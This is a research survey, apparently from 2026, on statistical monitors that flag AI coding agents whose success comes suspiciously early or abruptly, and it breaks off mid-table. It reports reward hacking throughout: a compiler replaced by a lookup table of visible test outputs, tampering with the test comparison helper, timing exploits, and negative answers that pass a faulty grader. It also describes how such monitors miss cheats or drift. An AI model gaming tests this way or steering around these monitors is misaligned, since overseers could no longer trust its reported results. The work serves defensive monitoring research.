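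Newer versions need less manual work. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a language model checks the session against grading notes, which reduces the need for custom checking software. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses changes that the environment reports, such as picking up an object or moving to the next page of an online shop. *SWE-MILE* adds the share of relevant files that the agent has read, excluding failed attempts to open them, so its measure can rise before any test passes.

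Subgoals measure progress poorly when they don't match the real route to success. *MileGPO* (2026) points out that successful agents also pass through states that contribute little. An honest agent may also find a shorter route. *CirrusBench* (2026), a test of customer service agents, counts skipped subtasks as a "Logical Jump" and treats a higher count as greater efficiency. A monitor looking for missing intermediate work might flag the same sessions.

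### The chance of eventual success

A more general measure is the probability that the agent will succeed, given everything that has happened so far:

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured progress almost directly. They rebuilt the state of the computer at a chosen step of a failed coding session, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted the successes. Plotting the success rate across a session's steps took 331 continuations on average. The standard error can be as high as 18 percentage points with eight continuations from a step, and 9 with 32. The method also requires an environment that behaves identically when replayed, and Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of 94 sessions. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes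 that the method is impractical for robots because nobody can reset the physical world at will.

This measure already accounts for how often the agent usually succeeds. In a successful session the curve ends at 1, so its total rise is 1 minus the agent's usual success rate on the task. If an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, the curve can rise by only 0.1. The main agent that Shen and colleagues studied solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts, which leaves almost no room for a jump on those tasks. The measure would also hide habitual cheating. If an agent nearly always finds the same loophole, its chance of passing the tests is close to 1 from the start, and using the loophole barely changes that chance.

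A trained model can estimate the probability with far less computation. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for web shopping, a grid world and a crafting game. They call the estimate "promise" and its change from one step to the next "progress". To avoid running many continuations from every step, they adjust each estimate toward the ones that follow it in the same session, and use the real outcome only for the last estimate. This kind of model is called a process reward model because it scores the steps as well as the result. It can give credit for useful detours. For example, an agent that must log in before posting a comment has to leave the page where the comment will go, which looks like a step backward but raises its chance of success.

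*EarlyEval* (2026) uses decision trees that can update the estimate after every step with very little computation. But such estimates may mostly reflect how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 sessions, although it uses no information from the sessions themselves. Within each task, its AUC is 0.50.

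Real predictors have a milder form of the same defect. On about 80,000 coding sessions, the AUC after five turns was 0.69 across all tasks but 0.54 among attempts at the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, these AUCs were 0.75 and 0.65. On a second collection of 67,074 sessions, the AUC within tasks stayed at about 0.50 for the first 20 turns. A progress curve from such a predictor would start at a plausible level for the task but reveal little about the particular session until late, if at all.

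The agent's own confidence is hard to use as a substitute measure of progress. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the actual success rate of 0.057. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was, though it also became somewhat better at predicting which attempts would succeed.

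### Time and effort to first success

The simplest measure is the number of steps, seconds or tokens before the first success. It requires only a log and some way to recognize success, so it works even when a task has no intermediate score. But it gives one number per session instead of a curve, and it is undefined for sessions that never succeed. Leaving those sessions out can make the baseline too fast. When Shen and colleagues ran a smaller model on the same tasks, 48% of its sessions reached the limit of 100 steps. Some of these might have succeeded later, but a baseline built from successes would include only the sessions that succeeded within the limit.

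The baseline also has to fit the agent. The smaller model averaged 85 steps per session and the larger one 61. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding sessions in which each agent's failed sessions were longer than its successful ones. When different agents were compared on the same task, the failed sessions were often shorter.

### One session on two measures

The time-zone session from the beginning shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the agent was honest and investigated the bug between its other edits, and the monitor has a list of five subgoals for the repair.

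| Test run | Subgoal just reached | Subgoals reached | Tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the file with the shared function | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | Reproduced a wrong time in a small example | 40% | 7.5% |
| 3 | Traced the error to the shared function | 60% | 7.5% |
| 4 | Found that the function ignores the sign | 80% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Corrected the line | 100% | 100% |

The subgoal curve rises in a straight line, while the test curve stays nearly flat and then jumps by 87.5 points. If the agent had instead opened the file and later altered the helper that compares answers, the test curve would have been identical, but the subgoal curve would have stayed at 20%. In this example, the two measures together distinguish the honest session from the dishonest one.

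The reverse also happens. In one session that Shen and colleagues replayed, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. Its estimated chance of success fell from 28% to zero, although a search changes no code and can't affect any test result. In 35 of their 47 failed sessions, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. In 17 of the 47, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss, and in the other 30 the chance fell more gradually. Nobody seems to have plotted similar curves for suspicious successes.

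Smoothing can also remove a jump. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws straight lines between completed subgoals to train a model that estimates progress. In one example, the agent completes the last subgoal at step 6, but the curve climbs steadily from 0.66 at step 4 to 1.0 at step 9. A monitor trained on such curves might report gradual progress when the number of completed subgoals had jumped.

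### Steps, seconds and tokens

The unit on the horizontal axis, such as steps or tokens, affects how early success appears to come and how steeply the curve rises. On an axis of steps, a quick file listing counts as much as 50,000 tokens of reasoning. If an agent reasons for that long and then makes one correct edit, its success looks abrupt on an axis of steps, while an axis of tokens shows the long reasoning that came first. The number of steps also depends on how a step is defined. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each thought, action and result separately, so a session of 20 complete cycles has 60 steps.

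Clock time depends on the speed of the model and the computer as well as on the work. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead a monitor. The monitor kept a "frustration" score that rose when an agent's actions went wrong and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raised an alarm whenever the score was 0.7 or more. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging sessions and changed only the time between actions.

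When actions were one second apart, the score barely faded between them, and in all 20 sessions the alarm stayed on almost constantly once it started. At 60 seconds, about a quarter of the excess faded before each new action, and only one session reached the threshold. At 150 seconds, none did. An error count that Modgil updated once per action raised the same alarms at every interval.

This monitor tracked errors instead of progress, but a baseline of tests gained per minute would have a similar weakness. In Modgil's timing runs, which used a small, fast model, the median gap between actions was 1.5 seconds. Modgil later reported in a correction that frontier models in a production setting acted more slowly. Switching models could therefore change a company's alarm rate even if the agents were just as honest as before.

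The interval between readings also affects how abrupt progress looks. If an agent passes eight more tests every two minutes, a monitor that takes a reading every two minutes records steps of eight, while one that takes a reading every ten minutes records jumps of 40.

Some tasks keep track of simulated time. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a simulated universe for agents to explore, an agent has 200 actions and can use a single one to wait for up to 24 units of simulated time. An agent that waits often may look fast when measured in actions, even though it takes a lot of simulated time.

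Researchers sometimes plot progress against the percentage of the session completed, which makes sessions of different lengths easy to compare. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn that a live monitor can't use this axis because the session's length is unknown until it ends. The axis would also hide success that comes too early, because a session of 10 steps and one of 100 would both finish at 100%.

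### Visible scores and hidden checks

An agent can aim at any score it can see, so a monitor may learn more from checks that the agent never sees. The difference between the two can itself be tracked through the session:

$$\text{gap}_t = \text{visible pass rate}_t - \text{hidden pass rate}_t$$

Zhao and colleagues recorded this gap at successive steps. In the run with the most dramatic change, the task was to write a C compiler. One early version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler, but the search finally selected a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored outputs.

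| Version | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The visible score rose by 44 points while the hidden score fell to zero. A legitimate breakthrough could have caused the rise, but probably not the simultaneous drop in the hidden score.

Even honest work can have a gap, because the hidden tests combine features that the visible ones check separately. Chance can also add to the gap. The tasks averaged 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. If these were random samples of equal difficulty, a program that could pass 80% of all such tests would often show a gap of several percentage points, and about one time in 20 the gap would exceed 13 points in either direction. The gap didn't reliably shrink as the work continued, and it grew in later steps for two of the three agent systems.

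A wide gap doesn't prove cheating either. On a database task, one program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself establish reward hacking.

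The same comparison works for continuous metrics. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents speed up small programs for graphics chips and showed them each program's speedup in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to measure how much of the speedup remained. By this test, their original agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, and its last automatically improved successor did so in 32%.

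Hidden checks must stay hidden from whatever is being optimized. Srikanth and colleagues showed the agent only public scores while improving it, and used private scores to decide which version to keep. But a second agent, which wrote the new versions, could read the private scores and was trying to raise them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the results on tasks not used in the selection.

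An agent can also influence a score it can't see. For example, if the score counts the relevant files the agent has read, opening one raises the score whether or not the agent uses its contents.

### Tasks without a usable measure

Some tasks have no intermediate score only because nobody has built one. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit and checks repeatedly whether progress continues, stalls or is lost. Open-ended research is harder to score because nobody knows the right intermediate steps in advance. For reasoning problems, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) counts how many points of a reference solution the model has reached, but an unsolved problem has no reference solution. If a client judges only the finished report, the verdict arrives after the session ends, so a monitor can't use it to measure progress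 along the way.

Without a direct measure of progress, a monitor can still use the agent's effort and its record of actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that reads signals such as the text of each step, tool errors and delays, and scores a step in about 200 microseconds. It learns from healthy sessions and needs no progress measure, but it must be retrained for each deployment. When calibrated on one model and applied to another, it raised false alarms in 75% of the second model's healthy sessions and had an AUC of 0.53. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUC to 0.89. Dubey built it to detect agents that loop, drift off their goal or run into repeated errors, so it may miss a session that succeeds too soon.

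## How would a jump detector for agent sessions work?

A jump detector would learn how honest sessions usually progress, measure how far a new session departs from that pattern, and flag it if the departure is too large. No known monitor does this for an agent's success, so the design below is a synthesis. It combines the personal ranges of anti-doping, the timing models of exam security and the control charts that factories use to notice when a machine has slipped out of adjustment. It has five parts:

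1. A set of reference sessions that auditors have judged honest.
2. A baseline that predicts progress from the task, the model and the session so far.
3. A surprise score that puts each step's departure from the baseline on a common scale.
4. An alarm rule that decides when the scores justify a flag.
5. A log of the steps around the jump, for the reviewer.

The worked examples use invented numbers.

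### Reference sessions and a layered baseline

Auditors should use the commands, the final files and hidden tests to decide whether a reference session is honest, and ignore the shape of the progress curve. If they threw out sessions because success looked sudden, they would remove honest jumps too, and the detector would then treat every later honest jump as an anomaly.

From these sessions, the designer estimates how long honest success takes:

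$$\ln T = \mu_{\text{task}} + a_{\text{model}} + b_{\text{session}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps before the first success, and $\mu_{\text{task}}$ is the typical value of $\log T$ for the task. The term $a_{\text{model}}$ is negative for a model that works faster than others, and $b_{\text{session}}$ is also negative for a session that is going faster than usual, perhaps because the agent has better tools. The term $\varepsilon$ is unexplained variation. As in the blood passport and the exam timing model, an estimate starts close to the general average and moves away from it as evidence accumulates.

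The layers are necessary because audited sessions are scarce. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 sessions, but with nine models and 20 projects, that is only about seven per combination, and many of those failed. With layers, the detector can draw on about 65 sessions for each project and about 144 for each model. This assumes that a model that is 30% faster than others on one project is about 30% faster on all of them. If a model had memorized one project's code, the assumption would fail and the detector would probably flag its sessions on that project.

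### An early success

Suppose honest agents take a median of 60 steps to solve a task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of honest successes then take between 33 and 109 steps. An agent succeeds at step 12, which gives

$$z = \frac{\ln 12 - \ln 60}{0.6} = -2.68$$

If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, only about 0.4% of honest successes come this early.

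But suppose the agent had already finished three smaller subtasks in half the usual number of steps. Because three subtasks are a small sample, the individual baseline lowers the expected median by only a third, from 60 steps to 40. This weakens the alarm, since the same success now has a $z$ of −2.01 and about 2% of honest successes would be at least as early.

That calculation leaves the standard deviation at 0.6, which is a little too generous to the agent. Some of the 0.6 reflected uncertainty about how fast this session would go, and the subtasks have reduced that uncertainty. Suppose sessions differ in speed with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each subtask varies around the session's own speed with a standard deviation of 0.6. The three subtasks then get a weight of

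$$\frac{3 \times 0.4^2}{3 \times 0.4^2 + 0.6^2} = 57\%$$

which produces the median of about 40 and also narrows the standard deviation of the prediction to 0.52.

| Baseline | Median | Standard deviation (log scale) | z at step 12 | Honest successes this early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 60 | 0.60 | −2.68 | 0.4% |
| Adjusted median | 40 | 0.60 | −2.01 | 2.2% |
| Adjusted median and spread | 40 | 0.52 | −2.32 | 1.0% |

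The adjustment would be a mistake if the agent had also cheated on the earlier subtasks. The baseline can't distinguish a fast agent from one that took shortcuts from the start, just as the passport can't detect doping that began before the first sample. A cautious designer would let earlier subtasks change the baseline only if someone had checked them.

### Scoring the size of a step

A step can be too large even if success comes at a normal time, so step sizes need their own baseline. In the time-zone session described earlier, the number of passing tests rose by 1, 0, 2 and 35 between test runs. Suppose the reference sessions on similar tasks contain 1,000 such changes, with an average of 1.6 tests and a standard deviation of 4.5.

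The normal distribution describes test gains very poorly, because most edits fix nothing and a few fix a great deal. This is a problem for the obvious score, the number of standard deviations above the average, if it is used to judge how rare a gain is. The 35-test gain scores 7.4. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 honest gains were at least that large. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one in a trillion would be.

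A safer method ranks each gain among the honest ones and assigns the $z$ that would have the same rank in a normal distribution:

| Tests gained | Honest gains, out of 1,000 | Surprise score z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 5 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 6 to 34 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 35 or more | 10 | 2.6 |

The suspicious step now scores 2.6, which is unusual but far from impossible. The comparison should also account for how many tests were passing before the step, because an agent that already passes 38 of 40 can gain at most two more.

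### The cumulative sum

The simplest alarm rule flags a session when one score exceeds a limit. It can catch a single large step, but it ignores a series of steps that are each slightly too large. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, was introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954 to detect such series. It keeps a running total,

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a limit $h$.

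*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains the two differences from a plain sum. Subtracting $k$ lowers the total while scores are normal, so only scores that stay above $k$ can raise it for long. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero discards old evidence of normal behavior. Without the reset, an agent that made no progress for 50 steps would build up a negative total that could hide a later burst of progress.

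With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, one step at $z = 5$ raises an alarm because it takes the total from 0 to 4.5. A run of steps at $z = 1.2$ adds 0.7 each time and raises an alarm on the sixth step, when the total reaches 4.2. The best $k$ is half the shift the designer wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a lasting rise of one standard deviation.

In the time-zone session, the total goes from 0.02 to 0, then to about 0.7 and 2.7, so there is no alarm. No single step could raise one by itself, because that would take a score of 4.5, and the highest possible score with 1,000 reference gains is about 3.3. Reaching 4.5 by ranking would take roughly 150,000 reference gains.

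The cumulative sum is therefore the wrong tool for the most obvious kind of jump. Bourazas notes that factories often run it alongside a chart that judges each observation separately, because that chart responds at once to large, abrupt changes. A jump detector would need both, along with the check for early success, and would have to split its false-alarm allowance among the three. If each had a 1% chance of flagging an honest session, together they could flag up to 3% of honest sessions.

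### Two hundred chances to be wrong

As with an athlete's many samples, false alarms build up over a long session. If each honest step has an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a session of 200 steps has a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 87\%$$

of containing at least one. Keeping the risk at 1% for the whole session would require a rate of about one in 20,000 per step. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, makes the same point about monitors that check each token of a model's answer. The answers in that study have about 120 tokens, so a 1% false alarm rate per answer requires a rate near 0.01% per token.

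For the cumulative sum, Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of honest steps before a false alarm:

$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

The table applies it with $k = 0.5$. The last two columns are rough estimates of how many honest sessions would contain a false alarm.

| Limit h | Honest steps per false alarm | Steps at z = 1.2 needed for an alarm | 60-step sessions | 200-step sessions |
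|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 6 | 15% | 45% |
| 5 | 940 | 8 | 6% | 19% |
| 6 | 2,570 | 9 | 2% | 7% |
| 7 | 7,020 | 10 | 0.8% | 3% |

The limit of 4 would flag almost half of the honest 200-step sessions. Raising it to 7 reduces that to about 3%, but the detector then needs ten moderately surprising steps to flag a session instead of six.

These figures assume independent steps with normally distributed scores, which real sessions won't have. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid both assumptions. They built their method to predict when an agent will fail, but their way of setting a threshold works with any score. For a jump detector, it would go like this:

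1. Run the detector on every honest reference session and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Sort these maximums.
3. Choose a threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than the permitted share of future honest sessions will exceed it.

A session triggers an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so one comparison covers every step, regardless of how long the session is or how its steps depend on one another. But the method assumes that future honest sessions resemble the reference sessions.

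It also needs enough of them. For a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the minimum is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Honest sessions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum of 299 audited sessions, the threshold is the highest score in the reference set, so a new session is flagged only if it scores higher than every honest one. Few projects could supply that many sessions of a single task. The designer would have to pool tasks, which is reasonable only if the baseline has already put their scores on the same scale.

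Researchers disagree about whether a simple threshold is good enough. Sadhuka and colleagues also tested a more elaborate score, which measures how much more a session's whole sequence of ratings resembles those of failures than those of successes. On a question-answering task with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, this score caught 78% of failures with a false alarm rate of 31%, while a threshold on the ratings caught 36% with a false alarm rate of 12%. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold was competitive with the elaborate method on math problems and harmful conversations, and raised alarms earlier.

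A simple threshold is probably the better choice for a jump detector for now, because it needs only honest sessions. The more elaborate score has to learn from many labeled examples of both honest and cheating sessions, and confirmed cheats are scarce.

### The log for the reviewer

A trajectory can contain hundreds of commands, so the flag should mark where the reviewer should look. For a large single step or an early success, the place is obvious. For an alarm that built up gradually, Bourazas gives the rule that the change probably began just after the cumulative sum was last at zero.

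In Bourazas's worked example, the alarm comes at observation 13 and the sum was last at zero at observation 7, so the estimated start of the change is observation 8. That is three observations too early, since the real change came at 11. An estimate can also be too late, so the log should begin several steps before the estimated start.

The log should include the commands and file changes from that point to the alarm, and the predicted and actual progress. It should also include the results of running the original tests on the code from before and after the jump. It should give the number of reference sessions behind the baseline for this task and model, since a flag based on five sessions deserves less trust than one based on 500. In the time-zone session, the decisive entry would be the last edit, which changed either the faulty function or the helper that compares answers.

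### Related monitors in 2026

Researchers have already applied several of these methods to AI systems. Dubey's monitor, described earlier, works most like a jump detector. It predicts each step from the ones before, treats the prediction error as surprise, and tracks the surprise with a cumulative sum. It takes its alarm threshold from the highest totals in healthy sessions. Across nine collections of real agent sessions, it detected 48% to 100% of the sessions in which Dubey had forced the agent into a loop, but at most 20% of those in which the agent received the wrong document.

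Dubey's results also show that a cumulative sum has a larger advantage when more steps follow the start of a failure. The monitor detected more failures than a simpler method that judged each step without memory, by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the failure and by 40 points when at least nine did. An agent that succeeds suddenly may submit its work at once, leaving no later steps to add up. This is another reason to judge single steps separately.

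Itkin used cumulative sums to detect where a model's answer starts to include false statements. With an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the fastest detector caught 24% of these points, after an average delay of 11.5 tokens. A simple linear detector had a delay of 30.8 tokens on the points it caught. Most of the improvement, 12.9 tokens, came from scoring each token better, and 4.5 tokens came from adding up the scores.

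Schirmer and colleagues likewise found that signal quality mattered a great deal. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of wrong math answers when they used ratings from a model trained to check each step, but about half when they used the answering model's own token probabilities. A better progress measure may therefore improve a jump detector more than a cleverer alarm rule would.

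*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes the general statistical argument for such monitors but reports no experiments. Xie proposes treating a deployed model as a process whose outputs depend on one another, and summarizing each interaction with a score. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a statistic computed from the scores crosses a limit. The limit has to control false alarms under normal conditions, even though the monitor checks the data repeatedly and can stop at any time.

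In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) replayed recordings of an agent doing simulated banking tasks. An attacker had planted instructions to make it transfer money or change a password. Two monitors counted the resulting security violations. One tested whether the violation rate was 50% rather than the normal 5%, and the other tested for a range of higher rates.

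| Monitor | Alarms in 48 attacked recordings | Average delay when it raised an alarm | No alarm | False alarms in 48 recordings without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative rate | 31 | 2.68 tasks | 17 | 0 |
| Range of rates | 25 | 2.36 tasks | 23 | 0 |

The delays look short partly because each recording covers only four tasks and the averages omit recordings with no alarm. The first monitor's formula requires two violations, so it could never raise an alarm before the second task. Stopping the agent at the alarm would have reduced the average number of violations from 2.00 to 1.56 with either monitor.

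Zero false alarms out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks. The recordings without an attack contained no violations in the 191 tasks that Singh could score, so there was almost nothing to trigger the monitors. Honest agents do make sudden progress, so avoiding false alarms would be much harder for a jump detector. A result of 0 out of 48 is also compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 7%.

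None of these studies tests abrupt success. Their monitors are meant to detect failing sessions, false or harmful statements, and security violations, and might well not flag an agent that reached a perfect score too soon.

### Where the comparison with athletes breaks down

An athlete's passport builds up over years, but a session may end with little history. The time-zone session produced only four changes in the number of passing tests. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a monitor for long conversations whose main version averages the last 20 available readings. Such a monitor would never produce an average in a session with five test runs.

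A subtask may also reveal less about an agent than a blood sample does about an athlete. In the earlier blood example, the first sample got a weight of 72%. With the numbers from the early-success example, one subtask would get 31%, and it would take six subtasks to reach 72%. The baseline for a short session must therefore come mostly from the task and the model.

#### Steps that depend on one another

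The passport treats an athlete's samples as independent, but an agent's steps can be seconds apart, and each builds on the last. Bourazas shows that a cumulative sum designed to give one false alarm per 200 observations gives one every 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. With a correlation of −0.5, it gives one every 743, so it becomes slower to detect real changes.

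Agents could produce either kind of dependence. Finding the cause of a bug may lead to several good edits in a row, while a very large gain leaves few tests still to pass. Bourazas handles dependence by predicting each observation from the earlier ones and monitoring only the prediction errors. Setting the threshold from session maximums also protects against false alarms caused by dependence, because the reference sessions contain the same dependence.

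#### Cheats among the reference sessions

A few undetected cheats would hardly change the median time to success, but they could make the threshold far too high. With 299 reference sessions and a target of 1%, the threshold is the highest score. If the auditors missed one cheat with an enormous jump, that session would set the threshold, and the detector would not flag any smaller jump. With 473 sessions, the designer could use the second-highest score, which limits the damage from one such mistake.

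Assuming only one mistake may be optimistic. Desai and colleagues found deliberate exploits in 26% of GPT-5.5's sessions and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. At GPT-5.5's rate, about 78 of 299 sessions would contain an exploit, and auditors who caught nine out of ten would miss about eight. At Claude Opus 4.7's rate, they would probably miss none. Reference sessions are therefore more trustworthy when they come from a model that rarely cheats, but that model may work at a different speed from the monitored model.

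#### Models that outrun their baselines

AI models improve much faster than athletes. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A detector using a baseline from the March results would have flagged almost any success in November as an anomaly.

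Even a smaller improvement can cause many false alarms. Suppose the detector flags any success within 12 steps. If the median honest success takes 60 steps, it flags 0.4% of honest successes. If a new model has a median of 20 steps and the same spread, it will flag about 20% of them.

Updating the baseline automatically, however, can hide gradual changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of whose answers changed over time. A baseline fixed early in the simulation raised repeated alarms as the agents legitimately learned new answers. A baseline that used only the last 200 rounds avoided most of these alarms. It detected an agent that began giving bad answers over 10 rounds but largely missed one that did so over 800. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

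A jump detector that learned from all recent sessions would have the same weakness. If a new shortcut spread gradually among a company's agents, early success would come to look normal. The detector should therefore update its baseline only from audited sessions.

Xie recommends suspending old guarantees after a major change and rebuilding them under the new conditions. A jump detector would therefore treat a new model like an athlete with no earlier samples, starting with a wide range and narrowing it as audits come in. If models differ in speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, five audited successes would give the new model's own record a weight of 78%. Learning how often its honest sessions produce extreme jumps would take far longer, because a 1% false positive rate would again require 299 audited sessions, unless the designer assumed that the new model's progress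 is as uneven as that of older models.

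## What have existing agent monitors shown?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a progress curve helps a monitor catch cheating agents. In the closest precedents, researchers used jumps in reward to choose which code to inspect, or measured how early in its reasoning a model could give a passing answer. Other monitors read the agent's reasoning and actions. They can work very well, but on one large dataset such a monitor missed more than half of the hacks when it was given only the actions.

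### A leap in reward as the trigger

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, came closest to flagging abrupt success. They trained a language model to speed up small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, with the speedup as the reward. When the reward made a "significant leap", a second model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the code for reward hacking and detected it more than 60% of the time.

They give no size for a significant leap, so others can't reuse the trigger or work out how often honest code would set it off. The 60% is the catch rate of the second model alone. If 70% of hacks caused a leap (an invented figure), the two stages together would catch about 42%.

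A separate rule in the same study defines a jump as a program running more than 3 times as fast as the original, or more than twice as fast as the previous best. The researchers timed any such program again on another chip of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%.

Timing a program twice exposes one-off errors, but not a trick that works on every chip. The model found one that distorted the timing by creating extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the chip. The reported speedup was 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. An earlier version of the paper, which already included the second timing, reported an average 17.7-fold speedup across 250 programs, while the current version reports 3.12-fold.

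Legitimate code produced even larger speedups. One task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The original code carried out the full multiplication, including the zeros. The model's version only scaled each row of the ordinary matrix and ran 64 times as fast.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, also used anomalous scores to help find examples for MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts that includes reward hacking. This is a sensible way to find cheating, but, as with the audit by Cui and colleagues, it makes the dataset a poor source for estimating how often cheating makes the score jump.

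### How early a passing answer is available

The method of Wang and colleagues, described at the beginning, cuts a model's reasoning short to see how soon it could give a passing answer. They call it TRACE, and its score is the area under the curve of average reward at the successive cuts:

$$\text{TRACE score} = \int_0^1 \bar R(p)\,dp$$

Here $\bar R(p)$ is the average reward when the model has seen only the first fraction $p$ of its reasoning. (This area is unrelated to the AUC used to rate monitors.) For math problems, they sampled five answers at each cut. With invented rewards and five cuts, the calculation looks like this:

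| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues judge whether a score is suspiciously high by comparing it with the same model's average score before training, when they assume it wasn't yet cheating.

They tested the method on models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one set of math problems, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. In the code problems, either the prompt contained a solution or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else". To check whether a model had used a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and looked at whether the model then failed.

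In a test with leaked answers and a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 on math, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning reached about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored less than 0.1. In a more realistic setting, where only a quarter to a half of the training problems had a loophole, TRACE scored above 0.8 on math.

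The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to catch an exploit. The model worked through the problem normally, then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, which a reader might mistake for a slip. But when TRACE cut the reasoning short, the model still gave negative answers, and the faulty grader accepted them.

Reading a model's reasoning works better when the shortcut takes effort. Wang and colleagues made some leaked answers harder to use, for instance by writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. The models then had to do the arithmetic in their written reasoning, where the large reader could detect it. The two methods may therefore complement each other, with TRACE catching shortcuts that take little effort and a reader catching those that take more.

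TRACE can give honest answers a higher score when the model reaches them easily. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer early, and a model that overthinks will have the right answer long before it stops writing. If the model already cheated before training, the threshold will be too high. One of the smallest models learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so there was none to cut short.

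The number of tests passing at each point in an agent's session is similar to TRACE's measure, because it is the score the agent would get if it had to submit its files immediately. But it leaves out anything the agent knows and hasn't yet written down. If an agent finds an answer file at step 10 and copies from it at step 100, the count stays flat for 90 steps. A closer equivalent of TRACE would restart the session from step 10, tell the agent to finish at once, and check whether it passes. Shen and colleagues restarted failed sessions in much this way, which took a lot of compute.

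### Does seeing the score help a monitor?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared a monitor that read a model's reasoning with the same monitor when it also received scores. They trained a small model on open-ended tasks, with a second model as the judge, and secretly added a 0.5 bonus to the judge's score for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could estimate when the model began to exploit the bonus.

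The model learned to hack in six of eight training runs. In each of those six runs, the monitor examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and had to find where the hacking began.

| Task and rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Monitor's estimate without scores | With scores |
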